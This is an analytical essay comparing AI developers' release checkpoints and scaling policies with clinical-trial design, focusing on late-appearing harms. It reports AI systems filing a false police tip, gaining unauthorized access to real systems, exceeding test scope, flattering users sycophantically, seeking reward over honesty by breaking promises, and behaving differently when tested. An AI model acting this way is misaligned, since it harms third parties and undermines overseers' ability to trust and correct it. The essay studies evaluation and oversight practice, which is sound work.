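| Release to selected users | The model has abilities that are useful but open to misuse | The same tests, plus vetting of applicants | The company | Users lose access but keep what they have obtained |
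| General release | The company judges the safeguards strong enough | Tests of the safeguards | The company | The company can withdraw the model, but its effects remain |
| Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | Abilities, safeguards and past decisions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Future plans can change |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy.

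Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that staff ran automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge on several snapshots of the model and reported the highest score from any of them. The most informative evidence came from slower tests, in which experts probed the model or biologists tried to plan experiments with its help. Staff ran these on one earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that it was about as capable as the final model.

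Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new snapshot as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company first held it back for 24 hours from tools that let it act on internal systems. A team ran checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and trying to persuade the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February.

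The most worrying behaviour was discovered only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic calls the 24-hour review a "coarse go/no-go check" and gives several reasons for what it missed. Rare behaviour takes many attempts to find, and the automated tester had trouble imitating very long tasks. Because only a small group had access, the model was also used for fewer kinds of work than it would be in ordinary use. The company still planned to repeat the review for later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, which suggests the practice has continued.

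### Access in tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so the partners were to use it for defence. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company planned to use what it learned to prepare later releases, much as investigators use a small early trial to design a larger one.

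By September, Anthropic was releasing models of this class in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos permits more of them and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the next pair on 9 November with the same arrangement. Applicants for Mythos 5.2 go through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

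This form of tiering limits who can do the most dangerous things with a model. It does less to produce evidence before exposure grows, because both versions come out on the same day and the wider group gets access without waiting for results from the narrower one. The April release was closer to a staged trial, but the policy did not specify how long the partner stage should last or what results would justify wider access.

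### How the timing rules changed

The first version of the policy called for new evaluations at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute measures progress from better methods as well as more computing power. A fourfold rise means that the model has improved as much as it would have with four times as much training computation.

Evaluators also had to leave a sixfold margin below the danger level, so a model that passed would still be below that level after another fourfold rise. Anthropic later dropped the margin because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be.

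The three-month interval between evaluations remained in force for about a year. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, because the teams had used the time to get better results out of the model. Version 2 extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the rule in more detail. Staff first made a preliminary assessment. If effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements to a finished model had accumulated, they carried out a comprehensive one, ideally within about a month. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. The comprehensive assessment had to include tests on versions without safety training, since that training can hide a model's abilities, and an informal forecast of how much the results would improve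 before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise.

Effective compute and a trial's information fraction both track progress by something other than calendar time, but effective compute measures how much the model has changed rather than how much is known about a fixed treatment. A fourfold rise in effective compute can make earlier test results out of date without adding any evidence about harm. An AI developer usually can't pool results from successive looks, as a trial does, because the model is somewhat different at each look.

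Version 3, in February 2026, removed the link between capability growth and testing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. These reports do not have to coincide with releases, so two further rules deal with models that arrive in between:

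- When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.
- When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

The 30 days start at the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. A Risk Report may also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before its publication. If Anthropic begins using a model internally just after that date and does not consider it significantly riskier, about seven months can pass before a Risk Report has to discuss the decision.

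Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before it published an analysis of the model in the system card. Internal use began on the day Anthropic announced version 3 and its first Risk Report, in which the most capable model was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic now has to review internal deployments that happened between reports and discuss whether they still seem reasonable in light of new information. Some conclusions have changed between reports. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August Risk Report downgraded a verdict from February. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low because of incidents that had become public in the meantime.

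### Who decides, and who checks

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring committee, but at Anthropic the people who build the product also decide whether to proceed. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, before deployment.

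Under version 3.4, the same two people approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it, then inform Anthropic's board and the trust. A report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

Outside evaluators have a growing role but no veto. An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. GovAI considers the new reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

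METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this outside work. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, took longer. It assessed models as they stood on 15 July and appeared on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later. The agomelatine trial had a similar problem, since all its patients would have joined before the first results were known.

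Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He proposes legislation requiring them throughout the industry, along with risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on the pace of development. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem between scheduled reviews, but the company would still decide whether to stop unless a law gave that decision to someone else.

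### Comparison with a trial protocol

A trial protocol fixes several things that protect investigators from their own hopes. The next table shows which of them Anthropic's policy fixes.

| Element of a protocol | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A model counts as over the threshold unless Anthropic shows it is far enough below | A threshold counts as crossed once Anthropic determines that it is |
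| Permitted error rate | None | None |
| Number of looks | None, but set triggers for each round | None, but a report every three to six months |
| Minimum wait before a decision | None | None |
| Rule for repeating a failed evaluation | Failure leads to stronger safeguards and a further assessment, with no limit on retests | None |

Version 2.2 came closest to a statistical test. In effect, its null hypothesis was that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic had to produce evidence to reject it. If the evidence fell short, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if nothing showed that it had. It would strengthen safeguards and, if it could not do so quickly enough, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until security was adequate.

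Version 3.4 has no such sequence of steps. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, but it promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Weak evidence, which led to stricter safeguards under the older rule, can leave a threshold officially uncrossed under Version 3.4, although Anthropic must still explain its overall view of the risk.

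All the time limits in both versions are deadlines for staff to finish testing or publish an analysis. Neither version sets a minimum observation period to allow slow effects to appear. The 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview did impose a wait, but it was part of the company's internal procedure.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was most specific about advance planning in its requirements for stricter safeguards on deployed models. It required Anthropic to specify beforehand what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review the system at reasonable intervals. The range and the intervals were left to be chosen later.

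Anthropic has also revised or clarified the thresholds, changing the one for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It publishes each change with its reasons, as investigators would publish an amendment to a trial. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose the changes, also see the test results. In a trial, that would raise the question of whether the results had influenced the new definition.

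### Why Anthropic prefers judgement

Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its main reason was that nobody can yet specify the right tests far enough ahead. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

Experience with biological risks strengthened this view. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because the outcomes of such studies were delayed until after more powerful models were available.

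According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy also no longer distinguished between models by early 2026, because the models did too well on them. The February Risk Report therefore based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

These are good reasons for not fixing the tests years ahead, but weaker reasons for leaving out the rest of a protocol. A company could decide how many times staff may repeat a failed test, or how long a partner release must last, without knowing which tests it will use next year. The statistical tests that let investigators redesign a trial midway would be harder for AI companies to use, because they depend on knowing how the results would vary if the null hypothesis were true, and it is unclear what that means for a survey of 16 colleagues.

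Some observers think the loss of firm rules is smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the announcement, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, even when outsiders took them as binding. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A trial's sponsor can also amend its protocol, but in that case a regulator later decides whether the evidence still counts.

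The threshold for automated AI research shows how much now depends on judgement. Under version 3.4, one way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August estimate was below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. That is so close to 2 that the result depends on how much uncertainty the rule allows, which the policy does not specify.

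METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Version 2.2 used a different threshold for AI research, but its general standard required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to have crossed a threshold. By that standard, a plausible crossing might have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

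On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, because much of the direct evidence arrives late. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Such a decision can come early enough to be useful, but, as with conditional power, its reliability depends on the assumption about what happens next. The filing does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Crossing the threshold brings plans for tighter security and closer monitoring, and can make outside review compulsory, but does not by itself halt training.

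## Harms of AI systems that appear after a checkpoint

Staff at a checkpoint can weigh only the evidence available at the time, and harm from a system that passed may come to light months later. What a longer wait would achieve depends on why the harm appeared late. A delayed outcome appears if investigators wait for it, while a delayed onset shows only in people who have been exposed for long enough. Some other AI failures look late because the tests measured the wrong thing or took place in the wrong conditions, and waiting longer would not have revealed them.

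| Case | Closest match in a clinical trial | What waiting achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Harm happens at once, but people learn of it late | Delayed outcome | The missing reports arrive |
| Harm needs long use | Delayed onset | The effect appears in long-term users |
| Behaviour appears later in training | Delayed onset in part, but the system itself changes | Nothing, unless staff test later versions |
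| Harm begins when users, tools or settings change | No delay; closer to a new dose or new patients | Nothing, until the change happens |
| Behaviour differs under test | No delay; a faulty measurement | Nothing |

### Harm that people learn about late

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police site with a form for witnesses, and the model filled it in as someone who might have seen the suspect. The company's explanation, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), was that the model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data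 and any "destructive" submission, but did not forbid submitting a form.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), detection took so long because Anthropic, which had begun to review old test transcripts in July, started with its cybersecurity tests and left tests that it considered lower-risk until last.

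This is a delayed outcome because the harmful act was complete on 18 July but was discovered later. In most trials, the delay has a fixed length that the designer can plan for. Here, the tip was in Anthropic's test logs from the start, and the length of the delay depended on when somebody searched them. A company cannot easily predict such a delay, but it can shorten it by searching its logs sooner.

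Testing continued in the meantime. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic shut down the process behind the police tip on the day it found the tip. If it had found the tip in July and restricted form submissions in all its tests, it might also have prevented the August visa applications.

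Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as "minimal". That fairly describes the damage, since the police department's system had marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. But the filtering is not evidence about the model's behavior. Anyone estimating how often a model does such things should count the submission in full, because the next one may reach a detective.

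An earlier incident, from January 2026, took even longer to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

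Opus 4.6 was the most capable model covered by Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February. The people who approved that report did not know about a break-in that had happened the month before. A trial's monitoring committee knows which patients still lack an outcome, but a company that has not searched some of its transcripts, or does not know that they matter, can easily mistake missing outcomes for good ones.

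### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that staff had when they decided to release the update.

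| Evidence before release | Result | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Any test for sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | A signal that separated good answers from pleasing ones |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | An instruction to look for sycophancy |

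OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A few experienced testers had misgivings about the update but could not quantify them. Its scores were good, and OpenAI released it, mainly because users had responded well to it in the A/B test. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Staff monitored the update over the weekend. By Sunday, about three days after the first users received it, it was clear that the model was not behaving as staff intended. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

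Little in this account points to a delayed effect, even though the model was judged sycophantic after its release. It was sycophantic from its first replies, and testers had sensed something wrong when they used it. A longer A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured approval. More users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, and a stronger argument for releasing it.

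The training made this worse, because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also included ratings of this kind, so the company had trained the model partly on the type of evidence it then used to evaluate the model. Irregular heartbeats were a similarly misleading measure in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

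Testing the changes separately did not reveal the fault either. The update changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had other warnings besides the testers' unease. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process included none of this work. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

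*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put more weight on time. It attributes the fault to a focus on short-term feedback and admits that the company "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". A person may well enjoy constant agreement on the first day and be worse off for it after a month. That could explain why first-day ratings are a poor guide to a user's interests, but not why staff missed a fault that was plain within three days. Whether constant agreement harms users more slowly is a separate question, which requires studies that follow people for longer.

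### Harm that needs long use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published such a study a month before the update. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

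Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily. Across all groups, people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent and to spend less time with others.

The second finding does not establish that long use causes harm, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. The trial randomized only how participants talked to the chatbot and about what. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use left people better or worse off than no use.

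Heavy use is also different from long use. If harm depends on minutes of use per day, it could appear in the first week among the heaviest users, and an early analysis that included enough of them could detect it. Only harm that depends on weeks of use has delayed onset in the sense that matters for a trial, because no user can show it in the first week.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, supplied the missing comparison by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships overall. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, but this is again a correlation. The trial was small and could easily have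 missed a modest harm. If its two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them would have 80% power only to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of trials, with 3,532 participants. The researchers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They varied how strongly the model tried to form a relationship with participants, who found a moderate setting most appealing. After a month, participants showed signs of still wanting the model's company, but using it had brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

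These trials make slow harm plausible but don't demonstrate it. Their clearest result is that what people like in a chatbot, or keep wanting, is a poor measure of what it does for them. Relying on that measure is also what went wrong with the GPT-4o update. None of the three trials lasted much longer than a month, so if dependence on a chatbot takes half a year to displace friendships, they would have missed that harm. A four-week trial of ipilimumab would likewise have missed the drug's survival benefit, which took about four months to appear.

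Fang and colleagues did find possible warning signs. People who formed emotional attachments more readily tended to be lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. A developer could measure both traits early. It is unknown whether they predict harm after six months or a year, and using them in place of the later outcome would require the kind of evidence that doctors lacked for irregular heartbeats.

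### Behaviour that appears later in training

Developers also test a model at several points during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and these look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

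*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart. The researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

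They applied this to versions saved during one training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
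|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second column, broken promises fall from 24% to 9%. An evaluator who tested only these copies, which had learned that the grader rewards honesty, might have concluded that training was making the model more honest. In the first column, broken promises rise. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

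Højmark and colleagues also studied harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions from the run on 14 sets of coding tasks, with 36 retrained copies of each version. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late versions. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the rise was not just a growing readiness to act on whatever the documents stated.

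The evidence comes from a single run without safety training, so it does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but smaller and mixed on the other two, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The documents may also have affected the copies in unintended ways. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its usual level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

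Results from other models suggest that the cause is not unique to o3. When researchers trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests for reward, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points. In a second open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that signs of unspoken reasoning about graders grew during Claude Fable 5's training.

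Tracking the grader helps in almost any task that has one, which may be why training encourages it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, broadening the mix of tasks could make the behaviour appear sooner than the amount of training would suggest. The o3 results do not test this, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than runs with different mixtures of tasks.

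With both delayed onset and late change during training, an early look understates what comes later. But a patient four months into treatment is still taking the same drug, whereas a late version of a model is a different system from an early one. A developer who stopped training and watched the early version of o3 for a year would not see the larger gap, which only tests on later versions can find.

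Developers therefore need to be careful about applying results from one version of a model to another. Anthropic argued that an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview was about as capable as the final model. That is a reasonable basis for carrying over results about abilities, but it would not be enough for tendencies such as reward-seeking, which can change a lot while a model's skills improve only a little.

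The right test could have given an early warning in the o3 run. With about 300 attempts in each condition, the early gap of 16 points is roughly four standard errors from zero, counting only the variation between attempts. A check at that stage could have detected the tendency, but not that it would grow so large. Reading the model's written reasoning might have been less informative. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two versions mentioned graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. However, earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on the same run found that such reasoning became more common, which suggests that this warning sign depends heavily on the tasks.

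### Harm that begins when the setting changes

The false police tip was also late in another way. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the model filled in the form. By then the task had changed, since Anthropic was sending the model to random live websites with permission to act on them. A released model itself does not change with use the way a patient's body changes under treatment. The harm began nine months after the release, but as soon as the model opened the police page.

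Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious example, which occurred while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

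That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one such action, so the behaviour was neither slow to appear nor rare in this setting. On a sealed network, testers could have repeated the challenge for months without affecting anyone outside. Separating the effect of internet access from that of the missing safeguards would require runs that varied one at a time. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

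The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed involved an unintended change of setting. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. A reviewer who read only the test plan would have thought the models could not reach any real organisation. The first search found three such break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts. This rate is far lower than 9 in 43, but the two are not directly comparable because the first includes only unauthorized access to real systems, while the second includes any action outside the test's scope.

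A trial would face the same difficulty if investigators doubled the dose halfway through or began to admit much frailer patients. The earlier outcomes would still be correct for the earlier patients, but they would be weak evidence about the new ones, and following the earlier patients for longer would not make that evidence stronger. Comparable changes to an AI system include new tools, a new group of users and the removal of a safeguard. Each can happen without any change to the model, so a developer that tests only new models may miss them.

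Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as Højmark and colleagues illustrate with transcripts. A good result may therefore reflect the test rather than how the model behaves elsewhere, however long the testers wait.

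## Whether AI checkpoints inherit the error inflation and the loss of power

An AI company that reviews a model several times before and after release seems to be in the same position as investigators who run interim analyses. If the comparison holds, repeated reviews should lead to more wrong conclusions, and each review should be less likely to detect danger when harm appears late.

No published work appears to apply the theory of delayed effects to checkpoints for frontier AI. The nearest papers treat release as a hypothesis test on immediately available evidence. For example, *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies systems that generate an answer, check it and decide whether to release it. It equates release with rejecting the null hypothesis that the system cannot give a reliable answer, and limits the probability of a false release. Calculations that add late reports to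 such a test are therefore new derivations from standard formulas, with illustrative numbers.

In a decision about a whole model, a false go means proceeding with a system whose risk is above the accepted limit, and a false stop means halting one whose risk is within it. Whether late harm raises the type I error rate depends on which of these mistakes is defined as the type I error in the test. The comparison with trials also rests on five premises, which AI practice only partly satisfies.

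### The premises of the comparison

The first premise is that data accumulate. They do during the staged release of one unchanged model, as in a trial, but not across tests of successive models. An AI company might reply that it hardly needs to accumulate data when it can collect millions of sessions in a week. But sessions from the same people partly repeat each other. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, a paper on product experiments at Meta, replace the number of days t with an effective number,

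n_eff(t) = t² / Σ Rᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between days i and j, and the sum covers all pairs of days. If every two days had a correlation of 0.2, a 14-day experiment would contain about as much information as four independent days. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a similar correction to safety tests, whose authors often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test carries only 29% of the information that its size suggests.

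Decisions also repeat, both for one model and across models. When each new model gets its own test, the error rate for each model needs no correction, but the public bears the combined risk from all of them. If a company tests ten dangerous models, each with a 5% chance of a false go, it has a 40% chance of releasing at least one.

The third premise is that early data stand for later outcomes. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless something links the two. Comparing two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, Kaur found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (They may be closer to what real attackers write, which nobody has measured at scale.)

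*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to supply the link. Its preregistered plan includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples. If no new kind turns up at least ten times, the researchers conclude that none is more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search finds every kind that occurs ten times or more. A judge labels the samples, so the method can measure what a model does in them, but not how months of use affect a person.

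Fourth, a trial tests the same treatment throughout. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have studied what to do when the system being tested changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats the failure rates before and after a change as two unknown numbers with a joint probability distribution. How much the old version's mileage counts then depends on what the assessor knows about how the two rates are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that applies evidence from the old version to the new one by assuming that the new version is an improvement.

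That assumption is riskier for language models, because further training can strengthen an unwanted tendency, as it did in the o3 run. Companies that use another company's model in their products may not notice a change. Zhou (2026), *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's update can change a product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same. Frequent updates also leave little time for reports to arrive. If people use a version evenly for eight weeks and reports take 30 days on average, about 45% of its incidents are still unreported when the next version replaces it.

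The last premise is that there is a comparison group. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system for apps in which some users keep the old version while others get the new feature, and a sequential test compares them as the rollout grows. A frontier model on general release usually has no control group. Some harms can be attributed to a model without one, as the false police tip was to Claude. But people also become lonely or harm themselves without using chatbots, so a count of such cases among users is not enough to tell how many the chatbot caused.

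Without a control group, analysts have to divide incidents by use. In a case study of self-harm and conversational AI, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents rose between two periods but use rose faster, so harm per use fell. Reporting delays can distort this ratio. If use doubles every four weeks and reports take four weeks to arrive, this week's reports come from a period with half as much use. Dividing them by this week's use makes the system look twice as safe as it is.

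Ordinary product experiments come close to meeting all five premises, and trial methods work well there. Perini and colleagues applied their design to about 2,000 experiments at Meta, with daily looks from the fifth day. It cut the average duration from 14 days to about 8, with a false-positive rate consistent with the permitted 10%. The outcome was a business metric that Meta could measure every day. A frontier model's most serious harms are rarer and slower to appear, and they can affect people who never used it.

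### What the null hypothesis decides

Regulators in other fields have long had to choose a starting assumption. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* describes the choice for a new chemical, which can be presumed unsafe until someone shows that it is safe, or the reverse. According to *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field studies under European pesticide guidance now start from the assumption that the product harms bees, because earlier tests have not excluded the risk. Under the usual assumption of no effect, people often treat a study's failure to find an effect as proof that there is none.

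*The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a paper on genetically modified crops, adds a practical reason to reverse the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a crop makes no difference, the more worrying error is missing a real effect, and investigators find it hard to keep the rate of that error at a chosen level. Reversing the null hypothesis gives anyone who wants to demonstrate safety an incentive to run a large and careful experiment.

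AI companies tend to change their starting assumption at a capability threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the "High" level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment.

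In these cases OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason to hold back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a similar burden of proof for the whole industry, under which developers should give a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. A stricter assumption that begins at a threshold also depends on someone noticing that a model may have reached it, so late signs would delay the extra protection.

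*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two starting assumptions, or null hypotheses. The null hypothesis for the model is that it meets a minimum standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs, and the one for the auditor is that their search will eventually find a group on which the model fails. Rejecting the hypothesis for the model shows that it has a weakness, while rejecting the one for the auditor shows only that the model passed this audit. The two conclusions are exact opposites only if the auditor, given enough time, is certain to find any weakness that exists. An auditor who scores outputs cannot be certain of finding harm that appears in users months later.

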